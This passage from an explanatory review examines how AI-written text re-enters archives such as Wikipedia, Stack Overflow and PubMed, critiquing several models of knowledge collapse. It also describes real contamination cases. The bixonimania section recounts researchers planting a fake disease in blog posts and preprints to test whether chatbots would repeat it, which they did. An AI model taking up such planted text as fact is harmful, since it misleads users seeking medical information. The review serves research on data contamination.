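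Other evidence on editing also suggests that AI has had little effect so far. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) tracked the numbers of edits, editors and new users on English Wikipedia from 2001 to July 2025 and tested whether they departed from their earlier trends after ChatGPT's release. It found some short-term changes but little sign of a lasting one.

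Editors settle disputes and agree on rules, such as the March 2026 ban on chatbot text, on separate discussion and policy pages. Work on these pages has declined relative to article editing, and a shrinking core of people does a growing share of it. These trends began long before LLMs, but they leave fewer people to deal with AI text.

New editors usually start as readers, so a loss of readers could reduce editing later. In its draft annual plan, the Wikimedia Foundation (2026) calls the fall in page views and visits from Google "a structural shift".

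### How checking works in the RGB model

A smaller supply of human answers would matter less if people filtered AI answers well. *Information Retrieval in the Age of Generative AI* (Garetto, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) models this filtering mathematically for a new topic that no archive covers yet. In the model, called RGB, the topic has three possible answers. Red is bad, and green and blue are good.

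Copies of these answers move between five places: outside sources such as experts and news organisations, the web, a search engine, training data and an LLM. People post answers on the web, where the search engine indexes them. The AI system answers from the LLM's training and from search results. When people publish something based on a search result or an AI answer, they add another copy to the web.

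At each step, the model picks a copy at random, so common answers come up more often. It then decides whether to pass the copy on, depending on the answer's quality, q. This is the relative merit that many experts with unlimited time would give it, and the three qualities add up to 1. The probability of passing is

(q + C) / (sum of q + C over all three answers)

A larger C means less care, because adding the same large number to every quality makes the differences between them matter less. If the blue answer has a quality of 0.5, the green one 0.4 and the red one 0.1, the probabilities are as follows.

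| C | Where the model uses it | Blue | Green | Red (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.08 | Choosing training data | 55.3% | 42.1% | 2.6% |
| 0 | Indexing by the search engine | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.1 | People reusing answers with care | 46.2% | 38.5% | 15.4% |
| 1 | People posting new answers, or reusing AI answers with little care | 37.5% | 35% | 27.5% |

With no attention to quality at all, each answer would get 33.3%, so C = 1 is not far from giving up on checking.

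Repeated checks add up. Suppose the three answers start out equally common and then go through the same check five times. Each answer's share becomes proportional to its (q + C) multiplied by itself five times. At C = 0.1, the bad answer's share is

0.2⁵ / (0.2⁵ + 0.5⁵ + 0.6⁵) ≈ 0.3%

At C = 1, it is still 11%. Even careless checking favours good answers in the end, but it takes much longer. In the full model, the bad answer never disappears, because people keep posting new copies of it.

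### What happens as AI use grows

Garetto and colleagues compared three scenarios by the share of bad answers among those that people had taken from search or AI and posted on the web.

| | No AI | Moderate use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search answers reused per day | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| AI answers reused per day | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| C when people reuse AI answers | – | 0.1 | 1 |
| Share of bad answers | Low | Lower than with no AI | About ten times higher than in the others |

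Moderate use probably helps because the LLM is trained partly on carefully curated data, so people who copy from it start with a better mix of answers than they would find on the open web.

The result for heavy use depends on the assumption that people will almost stop checking. In that scenario, C rises from 0.1 to 1, but the researchers also swapped the amounts of search and AI use and let ten times as many answers into the training data. They did not report a run with heavy use and careful users, so we can't tell how much of the tenfold increase comes from the loss of checking, though the share is probably not small.

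In both the moderate-use and heavy-use scenarios, about 60–70% of the LLM's information on the topic came from earlier AI answers that people had reused. Yet one scenario had fewer bad answers than a world without AI and the other had far more, so recirculation alone doesn't explain the difference.

We don't know whether people will become so careless. Garetto and colleagues cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions contained errors, and users overlooked the errors 39% of the time. That version of ChatGPT is now old, and newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, which could make the remaining ones easier to miss.

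Blending answers can increase the share of bad answers in the RGB model. In one version, the AI system mixes two randomly chosen answers in random proportions, with no preference for the better one. When people who use search also blend answers, the outcome depends on their judgement. With moderate AI use, those who always recognise the better source have the lowest share of bad answers of all. In the heavy-use scenario, blending roughly doubles the share of bad answers, and people's judgement makes little difference because few of them still use search.

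In Yu's experiment, by contrast, AI articles that combined several web pages were correct more often than the pages themselves. The RGB model rules out such an improvement because it assumes that AI can't tell good sources from bad. That assumption is pessimistic for current models, so this result from the model deserves less weight than the one about checking.

New topics are riskiest at the start, when bad answers can outnumber good ones by chance. In 30,000 simulations of the first 120 days under heavy use, this was much less likely to happen if the system often declined to answer until it had found more material. This also left more questions unanswered.

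Garetto and colleagues chose most of the model's numbers by judgement and say that its results mean little in absolute terms. Comparing scenarios is more useful because it shows that the effect of AI answers on an archive could reverse if people check less.

### How long good answers take to appear

Garetto's team also measured how quickly people produce good answers. They analysed 11.6 million questions from Stack Overflow and 1.1 million from its sister site for mathematics, and counted the answer with the most votes as the best.

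Half of the Stack Overflow questions had their first answer within 39 minutes and their best answer within 77 minutes. On the mathematics site, the figures were 34 and 47 minutes. But people may need much longer to recognise the best answer. For 10% of Stack Overflow questions, the best answer took more than a year to reach the top of the page. Some of that delay has little to do with difficulty, because votes arrive slowly on questions that few people read, and a software update can make a newer answer the right one.

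A chatbot replies within seconds, so for a new question it may have to rely on early answers that nobody has compared yet. Someone can then post its reply online before the best human answer gets any votes. As fewer people use Stack Overflow, sorting good answers from bad ones there will probably take longer.

### Could cheap answers shrink shared knowledge?

Economists ask more broadly whether people will keep learning things useful to others when AI gives them what they need for themselves.

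Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) starts from the idea that LLMs mostly return mainstream knowledge. People can use LLMs or put more effort into searching the full range of knowledge themselves. If using AI is much easier, too few people look for unusual knowledge, and the community's knowledge narrows. But people, unlike an AI model in training, can choose their sources, and they may still look for rare knowledge if they expect it to be worth the effort.

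Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study people's incentive to learn. They assume that a good decision needs both general and specific knowledge. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of diseases and specific knowledge of the patient, and the specific knowledge is useless without the general. When people make an effort to learn, they gain specific knowledge for themselves and add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares, but they make the effort only for the specific knowledge. AI supplies that knowledge directly, so people make less effort and add less to general knowledge.

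General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. If X is the precision of a community's general knowledge, then from one period to the next

1/(new X) = 1/(X + contributions) + change

Suppose the change is 0.1 per period and people contribute 5 units each time. Knowledge can then stay at X = 5, because 1/(5 + 5) + 0.1 = 1/5. If contributions drop to 2 and stay there, X settles at about 3.6, so the community knows less but its knowledge doesn't collapse.

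Collapse requires a feedback between knowledge and effort. In the model, learning about your own case is less rewarding when general knowledge is poor, so a fall in general knowledge reduces effort, which reduces general knowledge further. This can drive general knowledge to zero only if effort is very sensitive to its reward, with an elasticity above 4. At an elasticity of exactly 4, a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by 34%. If effort is less sensitive, more accurate AI still lowers general knowledge, but some always remains.

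If effort is that sensitive, the outcome depends on the AI's accuracy. Up to a certain accuracy, a community that starts with enough general knowledge keeps a high level of it, while one that starts below a tipping point loses it all. Above that accuracy, every community loses it. Moderately accurate AI can therefore leave people better off in the long run than extremely accurate AI. The MIT Stone Center's summary describes the resulting policy as a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. That would mean giving up better advice now because of a purely theoretical result, and the paper does not measure how sensitive effort is.

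For simplicity, the main version of the model assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension. If AI produces some general knowledge by itself, more accurate advice still reduces human effort, but general knowledge no longer falls to zero. They expect AI to produce such knowledge best where a machine can check the result, as in games, algorithm design and formal proofs. Programming partly meets this condition because a model can run its own code, so the loss of Stack Overflow may harm later answers less than a similar loss would in medicine or history.

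AI could also help people pool what they know, and in the model better pooling always makes people better off and collapse less likely. When AI provides both pooling and personal advice, the original result holds only if pooling doesn't improve too quickly. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a follow-up by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), suggests that a system that learns from nearby or topic-specific data reliably improves what people learn, whereas a single global system that updates too quickly does not.

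Critics have mostly questioned how the model represents people. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations never overlap and that everyone within a generation is identical. Real communities include older people who pass on what they know and people who care more than others about learning. Robbins argues that including them would change the main results about stability. neosimbionte, in *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, adds that efficiency isn't the only reason people learn. Both objections seem fair, because a small group that keeps learning whatever the reward would stop contributions from falling to zero. Nettasinghe and Zhao even assume that accurate AI answers raise human skill.

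The economic argument fits Stack Overflow better than Wikipedia. Someone who posts a programming question wants to solve a problem at work, and the public record is a by-product. Once a chatbot solves the problem, that person has no reason to post, and the volunteers who used to answer have less to do. Wikipedia's editors mostly write for other people, so a chatbot takes away less of their motive. This may be why questions on Stack Overflow have almost disappeared while editing on Wikipedia has hardly changed. Han and colleagues warn that volunteers' motivation could also weaken if they start to feel that AI already gives people the help they need.

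## How do archive quality, AI accuracy and human skill change together over time?

The RGB model tracks bad answers on one new topic, and Acemoglu and colleagues focus on people's incentive to learn. Nettasinghe and Zhao, who presented their work at the ACM Web Conference in April 2026, use one set of equations for an archive, the AI trained on it and the people who use both. In their model, a small flow of AI text makes the archive larger but somewhat less accurate, while a large flow causes its quality to collapse. Both results assume that AI answers are always less accurate than the archive, and without that assumption the equations can predict the opposite.

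### Five quantities that affect one another

The archive's size, K, is the number of items in it, such as articles or code repositories. Each month, people and AI add items, and 1% of the existing ones drop out because of retractions, dead links or age.

Quality, q, is the average accuracy of those items on a scale from 0 to 1. Human contributions have an accuracy of 0.95 in the main simulations. AI contributions move q towards the accuracy of AI answers.

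The AI model's skill, θ, also runs from 0 to 1. Training on the archive moves θ towards a target that rises with the archive's quality and, much more slowly, with its size. Expanding the archive from 100 items to 1,000 raises the target by only 50%. People's feedback on answers pushes θ towards 1, with more effect when they ask more questions.

Human skill, H, has a maximum of 100. Studying the archive moves H towards a ceiling that depends on how much good material the archive contains. AI answers also add to H, while forgetting and turnover reduce it by 5% each month.

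Queries (Q) is the current volume of questions people ask AI. Skilled people ask fewer, so Q gains about 13 a month when human skill (H) is 10 and about 3 a month when H is 40. Q also loses 1% of its value each month.

Answer accuracy, a, depends on both the model and the archive:

a = σ(θ) × q, where σ(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

If the archive is 90% accurate and σ(θ) is 0.6, the AI is right 54% of the time.

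AI text then has to pass an admission gate, which stands for editors, peer reviewers or whatever else decides what an archive keeps. The share that gets in is

g(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (a − threshold)))

Half of the AI text gets in when its accuracy equals the threshold. At ten percentage points below the threshold, 27% does.

The human inflow is a human contribution rate multiplied by H. The AI inflow is an AI contribution rate multiplied by Q and by g(a). Each month, the archive then changes as follows:

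change in K = human inflow + AI inflow − 0.01 × K

change in q = (human inflow / K) × (0.95 − q) + (AI inflow / K) × (a − q) − 0.001 × q

Dividing by K means a new item shifts the average less in a large archive. The last term accounts for items becoming less accurate as the world changes.

### One month, worked through

The simulations start with K = 100, q = 0.5, θ = 0.3, H = 10 and Q = 50. Initial answer accuracy is therefore σ(θ) × q = 0.574 × 0.5 = 0.287. With a threshold of 0.5, the gate admits 10.6% of AI text.

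The table compares a healthy case with one in which AI dominates the inflow, and shows what happens in the second case if the threshold is higher.

| | Healthy | AI dominates | AI dominates, stricter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI contribution rates | 0.5 and 0.05 | 0.05 and 0.5 | 0.05 and 0.5 |
| Gate threshold | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Human items added | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AI items added | 0.27 | 2.66 | 0.15 |
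| Effect of human items on q | +0.0225 | +0.0023 | +0.0023 |
| Effect of AI items on q | −0.0006 | −0.0057 | −0.0003 |
| Effect of ageing on q | −0.0005 | −0.0005 | −0.0005 |
| Total change in q | +0.021 | −0.004 | +0.001 |

When AI dominates, it adds five times as many items as people do, even though the gate rejects almost nine-tenths of its output. With a threshold of 0.8, the gate admits only 0.6% of AI text, and quality rises slightly instead of declining. But the archive also starts to shrink, because it loses one item a month and gains about 0.65.

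The small rise in quality doesn't last either. Q grows by about 13 a month at first, and the AI inflow grows with it. Q reaches roughly 280 in under two years, and from then on AI text lowers quality by more than human text raises it. If nothing else changes, quality eventually settles at about 0.37, well below where it started.

### Where the equations settle

Nettasinghe and Zhao plot nine regimes, each with its own settings, and describe how the curves move. In eight of them, the curves level off. The next table gives approximate steady levels, found by setting all five rates of change to zero at the published settings.

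| Regime | Archive size | Quality | Answer accuracy | Human skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2,100 | 0.86 | – | 42 |
| Healthy growth | 2,800 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 43 |
| Healthy growth, stricter gate | 2,200 | 0.84 | 0.57 | 42 |
| AI dominates the inflow | 800 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 15 |
| People rely on AI for learning | 2,400 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 31 |
| Both of these problems | 800 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 7 |
| Both, with strong human feedback to the AI | 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 11 |
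| Both in a milder form, stricter gate | 1,100 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 26 |

In healthy growth, AI makes the archive about a third larger than it would otherwise have been, but lowers its quality by ten points. Human skill hardly changes. Whether the larger archive is worth the lower quality depends on what the extra items cover. Articles on villages nobody had written about may be worth a small loss of average accuracy, but the equations treat all items as interchangeable.

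In the worst regime, poor AI text lowers the archive's quality, so people learn less from it and ask the AI more questions, which produces more AI text. The AI also trains on the worse archive and gives worse answers. But most of the damage comes from the AI-dominated inflow, which lowers quality to 0.15 even without this feedback.

If each step is a month, as in the fits to real platforms, the simulations of healthy growth cover 83 years and those of the worst case cover 167. The settings stay the same throughout, which is implausible given how much AI systems have changed since 2022.

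### Can a stricter gate or human feedback rescue the archive?

Nettasinghe and Zhao conclude that a strict gate works as a "quality firewall" that prevents collapse even when AI dominates the inflow and people rely on it for learning. But compared with the worst case, the simulation behind this conclusion had not only a stricter gate but also a human contribution rate five times as high (0.25 instead of 0.05) and a lower AI rate (0.30 instead of 0.50). Solving the equations for all four combinations of gate and rates separates the effect of the gate from that of the rates.

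| Resting level of quality | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rate 0.05, AI rate 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Human rate 0.25, AI rate 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

The stricter gate helps in both rows. But by itself, it leaves quality in the worst case at 0.26, about half its starting value, with an archive of only about 150 items. More human contributions with the looser gate give a better result. In this model, a gate can protect an archive only if people keep adding to it.

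Strong human feedback improves only the AI model's skill. When the feedback setting rises from 0.03 to 0.5, that skill climbs to about 0.7, but the archive stays poor. Nettasinghe and Zhao's formula for accuracy multiplies the model's skill by the archive's quality, so the model's answers are still only about 8% accurate. They nevertheless take the higher skill to mean that a good enough model can treat the archive as scaffolding and escape model collapse.

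The ninth regime never settles. When human skill dips, the number of questions rises sharply. Feedback from those questions briefly improves the AI, but the added AI text then lowers the archive's quality and human skill again. This cycle requires extreme settings, in which losing one point of skill (out of 100) raises the flow of new queries by 146%, compared with 5% in the other regimes, and task difficulty is a thousand times higher. The equations can produce the cycle, but nothing suggests that a real archive behaves this way.

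### How people learn in the model

In the regime where people rely on AI for learning, the rate of learning from the archive falls from 0.05 to 0.03, and the rate of learning from AI rises from 0.03 to 0.05. These changes don't offset each other, because the two rates multiply quantities of very different sizes. The archive rate multiplies the gap between people's skill and their ceiling, which can be 50 points, while the AI rate multiplies answer accuracy, which is less than one.

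As a result, AI answers can add at most about 0.04 points of skill a month in this regime, whereas studying the archive adds about 1.5. Human skill falls from 43 to 31 because people study less and learn almost nothing from the AI answers they use instead. If AI tutoring were as effective as reading, replacing study with AI might do no harm. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether learning from AI makes people less skilled.

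Nettasinghe and Zhao's model also fixes in advance how much people study, so more accurate AI never discourages anyone and always improves human skill a little. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, more accurate AI reduces people's effort. The models therefore differ on whether better AI is good for human knowledge, which depends on how strongly people's effort responds to it. Kallel (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, argues for measuring that response, and regards the loss of shared knowledge in Acemoglu and colleagues' model as a credible side effect of AI that need not end in catastrophe.

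### Why AI text always lowers quality here

The most important limitation is that the formula for answer accuracy caps a at 0.73 × q, because model skill can't exceed 1 and σ(1) is 0.73. AI text is therefore always at least 27% less accurate than the archive it enters, however good the model becomes, so adding more of it can only lower average quality.

Nettasinghe and Zhao do not seem to have intended a limit this low. In a footnote, they write that AI accuracy reaches the human level of 0.95 when a well-trained model relies on a high-quality archive. But even with an archive quality of 0.95, their equations limit AI accuracy to 0.69.

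This also changes the meaning of the strict gate. The AI can never reach an accuracy of 0.8, so raising the threshold that far comes close to banning AI text. We would expect an archive to do better with this threshold, because it keeps out text that is certain to make the archive worse.

*Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) presents a smaller model of the same loop, with three variables: human thinking ability, data quality and AI capability. It makes a similar assumption, that each unit of AI text reduces data quality by a fixed amount, whether the text is right or wrong. In this model, more capable AI also produces more text, so it reduces data quality more.

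Wu and colleagues report a critical level of AI use beyond which the system tips from growth into decline. The linear equations they simulate don't seem to have such a tipping point. At any level of AI use above zero, the equations have a single equilibrium, which is always stable, and data quality at that equilibrium falls smoothly as AI use increases. The threshold in their plot is where the curve of data quality against AI use bends most sharply. Wu and colleagues call the model conceptual and say they did not intend it as a validated description of society.

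### What changes if AI text can be better than the archive

Some evidence suggests that AI text can be more accurate than what an archive already holds. In Yu's experiment, the AI articles were correct more often than the original web pages. *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)"* (Bayer, 2024) reviews a preprint on WikiCrow, an AI system that writes articles about genes. WikiCrow's articles had fewer reasoning errors than the human-written ones on Wikipedia. Both cases are narrow, and WikiCrow is now an old system, but they rule out 0.73 × q as a general limit.

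If AI answers in the worked example were 80% accurate instead of 28.7%, with everything else unchanged, the ordinary gate would admit 95% of them. In the case where AI dominates the inflow, quality would rise by 0.073 in the first month instead of falling by 0.004. A stricter gate, with a threshold of 0.8, would now slow the improvement, reducing the gain to 0.039.

The archive without AI settles at a quality of 0.86, so adding AI text with an accuracy of 0.80 would lower its quality. The same model could therefore damage a carefully edited archive even if it would improve a neglected one.

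An archive can also benefit from AI text that is mostly wrong, provided its reviewers can pick out the correct items. Real reviewers try to do this, but the model's gate controls only how much AI text gets in. The text it admits is no more accurate than the text it rejects.

To see how much this matters, suppose reviewers accept 30% of correct AI answers and 3% of wrong ones. If 28.7% of the answers are correct, as at the start of the simulations, the reviewers accept

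0.287 × 30% + 0.713 × 3% ≈ 10.8%

of the total, about the same share as the model's gate. But 80% of what they accept is correct. In the case where AI dominates, quality would then rise by about 0.010 in the first month. The number of AI items would be almost the same as before, and the only difference would be which ones got in.

### The PubMed and GitHub cases

Nettasinghe and Zhao also chose settings to represent two real archives, PubMed for biomedical research and GitHub for code. In their simulations, PubMed reaches high quality with relatively little AI text, while GitHub grows more and settles at a lower quality.

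| Setting | PubMed | GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| Human contribution rate | 0.32 | 5.0 |
| AI contribution rate | 0.05 | 4.26 |
| Accuracy of human contributions | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Share of items dropping out each month | 1.0% | 2.3% |
| Gate threshold | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The PubMed simulation starts with the archive's growth of about 0.37% a month and splits it using Kobak's estimate that 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024 were written with help from LLMs. That estimate came from papers that PubMed already listed, so the AI-assisted ones had passed peer review. The model then sends them through a second gate with a threshold of 0.90. Since AI accuracy can't exceed about 0.72 with these settings, this gate always admits less than 3% of them. The simulated PubMed stays accurate largely because the second gate rejects text that the real PubMed had already accepted.

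The calculation also counts every AI-assisted paper as an AI contribution, although many are human research with AI-polished English. The share is out of date, since Holzwarth and colleagues' latest estimates are several times higher.

The units are also inconsistent. The rate of 0.32 represents the human part of PubMed's actual monthly growth, but the equation multiplies it by human skill, which starts at 10. As a result, the simulated archive initially grows 2.2% a month, about six times as fast as the real one.

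The GitHub settings probably count AI code twice in the same way. They use GitHub's report that its assistant Copilot generated about 46% of developers' code. If that figure refers to code developers had kept, the code had already passed their own check. The threshold of 0.60 is based on a separate finding that developers accept about a third of Copilot's suggestions.

Most of the difference in quality between the two archives comes from settings unrelated to AI. In the equations, quality would settle at 0.94 for PubMed and 0.83 for GitHub without AI text, compared with 0.94 and 0.81 with it. AI makes little difference to GitHub because the simulated programmers become highly skilled and almost stop asking questions, so AI text makes up only about 4% of the inflow.

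The 0.99 for human papers is also hard to defend. It is the specificity reported for medical diagnosis, which is the share of healthy people a test correctly clears, and the cited source is a review of AI methods for reading heart recordings. It does not measure how often biomedical papers are right. The formulaic health papers that Suchak and colleagues examined suggest that accuracy is well below 99% in at least some parts of the literature.

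### The fit to Wikipedia

Nettasinghe and Zhao estimated contribution rates for English Wikipedia, instead of choosing them, from monthly data on new pages, editors who made at least five edits, and page views in millions. They fitted the equation for archive size separately to the 33 months before ChatGPT's release and the 33 months after it.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Human contribution rate | 0.70 | 0.22 |
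| AI contribution rate | Almost zero | 0.96 |
| Share of pages dropping out each month | 0.41% | 0.0001% |
| Typical error, in pages per month | 1,814 | 867 |

They interpret this as a partial shift from human to AI additions. That sounds plausible, since other researchers have found AI text in new Wikipedia articles, but this fit is weak evidence for it because none of the three data series records whether a person or a model wrote a page.

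Page views stand in for the number of questions people ask AI, but the two have probably moved in opposite directions. Chatbot use grew enormously after 2022, while visits to Wikipedia fell by 23% between 2022 and 2025, according to an outside estimate cited by The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper. The AI rate of 0.96 therefore describes how new pages relate to Wikipedia's readership after allowing for the number of editors. Anything else that changed how many pages each editor creates could affect this rate.

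The fall in the human rate may be mostly a side effect of the dropout rate. English Wikipedia had about 5.9 million articles in early 2020, according to Pew Research Center. Losing 0.41% of them a month would remove about 24,000 pages, more than the number of new pages in most months. After ChatGPT's release, the fitted loss from 6.9 million articles is about seven pages a month, although Wikipedia's editors surely kept deleting and merging pages.

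If the archive grew by 20,000 pages a month in both periods and the number of editors stayed the same, people would have to add about 44,000 pages a month before ChatGPT, to cover both growth and losses, but only about 20,000 afterwards. The human rate would fall from 0.70 to about 0.32, which is about four-fifths of the reported drop, with no AI text and no change in what editors do.

Nettasinghe and Zhao tested a version with one very low dropout rate for both periods, and they say their conclusions hold. The numbers they give for this test are for the period after ChatGPT, when the dropout rate was already close to zero. A shared low rate would mainly reduce the human rate for the earlier period, which would make the apparent fall smaller.

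The general pattern also holds in their other checks. For example, using the previous month's page views makes little difference. If the gate admits all AI text, the AI rate rises to 1.10 and the model fits the total number of pages less well, which they take as a sign that moderation matters. But all of these checks use page views to represent AI queries, so none of them can show whether the AI rate measures AI text.

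The fit can be compared with a direct count. English Wikipedia gets about 7.5 billion views a month, according to Pew Research Center's figures for the past decade. At the gate's starting level of 25%, the fitted AI rate would produce about 1,800 AI pages a month, roughly a tenth of all new pages, and the share would rise as the model's skill improved. When Brooks and colleagues ran detectors on articles from August 2024, the detectors flagged about 5%. Both figures could be right, since detectors miss some AI text, but only the 5% figure comes from examining the articles.

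Nettasinghe and Zhao acknowledge many of these weaknesses. They say that other formulas or settings could move the boundaries between regimes, and that different settings might explain the PubMed and GitHub data equally well. Their model leaves out individual items, platform incentives and differences between users. They describe the Wikipedia fit as a proof of concept, not a test of cause and effect.

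## Has the loop been observed outside simulations?

Nettasinghe and Zhao's fit to Wikipedia can't separate AI-written pages from human-written ones, so it doesn't show whether AI text is making real answers worse. Tracing claims from an archive into later answers gives more direct evidence. Researchers and journalists have documented each part of the loop in at least one real case, but none of the cases below documents the whole loop beyond doubt, though ChatGPT's use of Grokipedia comes closest. Leading models have become far more capable, which counts against a large general loss of accuracy so far but doesn't rule out losses on rare topics.

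### What a full observation requires

To observe the whole loop, someone has to show that AI-written text entered an archive, that a later system used the text, and that the system's answer was worse than it would have been without it. The last part is the hardest to show because it requires comparing the answer with one the system never gave. A chatbot that gives a wrong date and cites an AI-written page might have given the same wrong date without that page.

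| Case | AI-written text entered an archive | A later system used it | The answer was worse because of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bixonimania, an invented disease | Not shown, since researchers planted the text | Yes | Yes |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | No, it began with scanning and translation errors | Very likely, in training | Only in tests of text completion |
| Machine-translated Wikipedia articles | Yes | Yes, in training | In research models |
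| Grokipedia | Yes | Yes, in search | Probably, in at least one answer |
| A preprint about millipedes | Yes | Not shown | Not shown |

The millipede preprint appeared on Preprints.org in June 2023. Retraction Watch's *Withdrawn AI-written preprint on millipedes resurfaces, causing alarm* (2023) describes how a researcher named Enghoff learned of it from an automatic email about a citation of Enghoff's work. The preprint's citations were garbled, and some of the cited papers did not exist. It came back online after being withdrawn, so removing AI text from an archive once may not be enough. Enghoff thought this case was too obvious to miss but worried that subtler ones would go unnoticed.

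### A disease that researchers made up

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and colleagues invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They published two blog posts and two preprints about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the acknowledgements mention the Starship Enterprise, and at least one of the preprints states, "This entire paper is made up."

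Chatbots repeated the claim within weeks. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to too much blue light. Some of these answers were to questions that named bixonimania, and they are weaker evidence because a chatbot may treat an unfamiliar term as real. But others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light that didn't mention the name. Nobody had used the word before the team did, so it must have reached those answers, directly or indirectly, from the planted text. We can therefore be confident that the answers would have been better without that text.

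The dates also suggest how the word reached the chatbots. The first blog post went up on 16 March 2024 and the first preprint on 26 April. Training and releasing a model usually takes months, so the April answers probably came from live search, and mostly from the blog posts. Osmanovic Thunström had wanted to show students how text gets from Common Crawl into trained models. The word may have reached models that way later, but the April answers aren't good evidence that it did.

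Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies to a user who described the symptoms. They brought up bixonimania only after the user had ruled these out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

Then a real paper cited the disease. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports on 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. Patients with mild cases averaged 3.1 hours of screen time and those with severe cases 6.6 hours, though only 11 patients had severe cases. In discussing this correlation, the paper calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light, which makes the fake disease a possible explanation for the result. The journal, *Cureus*,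 retracted the paper in March 2026, 16 months after publishing it.

Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation in a peer-reviewed journal made chatbots treat the disease as more real. This is plausible and would be another case of citogenesis, but it is based on impressions rather than a comparison of answers before and after the citation. Several chatbots began giving corrected answers after *Nature* reported on the experiment in April 2026, so new text in an archive can also correct later answers.

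People planted this error on purpose, even if a model helped write it. The case therefore shows how easily false text gets into answers, but not that models' own mistakes reappear in later answers the same way.

### A scanning error that models learned

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a meaningless term that had appeared in 22 papers by April 2025. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace it to two unrelated accidents. Software used to digitise two papers from the 1950s joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. In 2017 and 2019, two Iranian papers used the term in English captions and abstracts. This was apparently a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", a standard technique, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

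To test whether models had learned the term, the researchers gave them snippets of the original papers and checked how they continued the text. GPT-3 consistently produced the meaningless term, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. In one version of GPT-3.5, continuations with the term were 2.2 times as likely as the next most likely one. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it. Snoswell and colleagues conclude from public information about these models' training data that the term most likely came from Common Crawl.

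This is good evidence that an error in an archive can get into models through training and persist in later ones. But continuing a snippet of an old paper is an unusual task, and a student who asks a chatbot how to photograph bacteria might never see the term. The models in this test are also no longer current.

It is much less clear whether models put the term back into papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who searches for fraudulent research, suspects that an AI model picked it up from the scan and that a network of fraudsters then copied the model's text. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* presents this as speculation. Translation errors and ordinary plagiarism could also explain these papers. The first paper to draw attention was in print by November 2022, when ChatGPT had barely been released, although GPT-3 was already available.

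Experts did not always remove the term even after others had pointed it out. It appears in a 2024 paper on bacterial cellulose made from date syrup. The publisher, Elsevier, at first defended it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although bacteria are not plants. Elsevier later issued a correction. Springer Nature retracted another paper that used the term, and MDPI corrected a third by changing it to "scanning electron microscopy".

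### Machine translation in small languages

Some Wikipedia editions in small languages contain a lot of machine-translated text, often produced by AI systems older than today's chatbots. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, a 2025 article in MIT Technology Review, describes how Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition around 2021 and began by deleting almost everything in it, because he believed the edition could not survive otherwise. Trond Trosterud, a computational linguist at the University of Tromsø, expects AI models for such languages to reflect the faults of their Wikipedias.

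Developers train multilingual models on these Wikipedia editions. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) cites earlier findings that some editions include machine-translated text that native speakers can't understand. Researchers also use Wikipedia to build machine translation tests. If bad translations get into a test, a model could score well by reproducing them, and its high score would hide the problem.

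In languages with little online text, most translated text on the web is machine translated, according to *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024). The more languages a sentence appears in, the worse its translations tend to be. Much of this material seems to come from low-quality English pages made to earn advertising money, so even a perfect translation would add little of value.

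One comparison using real archive text suggests that training on automatically produced articles makes models perform worse. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024), a study of the Egyptian Arabic Wikipedia, describes earlier experiments by Alshahrani and colleagues. Models they trained on articles written by bots, or translated automatically with templates, did worse than models trained on human-written articles. These were research models, including some that learn by filling in missing words, not chatbots that people use for answers.

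*How Good is Your Wikipedia?* tested the effect of removing suspect text. Its researchers deleted duplicates and text in the wrong script from every edition except English, then trained models on what was left. These models often did as well as models trained on the full editions, and sometimes better. The filters didn't specifically target machine translation, so the result shows only that much of the deleted text was of little use.

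Alshahrani and colleagues compared machine-made articles with human-written ones. For people who speak a small language, the most important comparison may be between a translated article and no article, because that is often the choice where there are few volunteers. A poor article could still be better than nothing for some questions, but it could also mislead a model about the language's grammar, which would affect answers on every subject.

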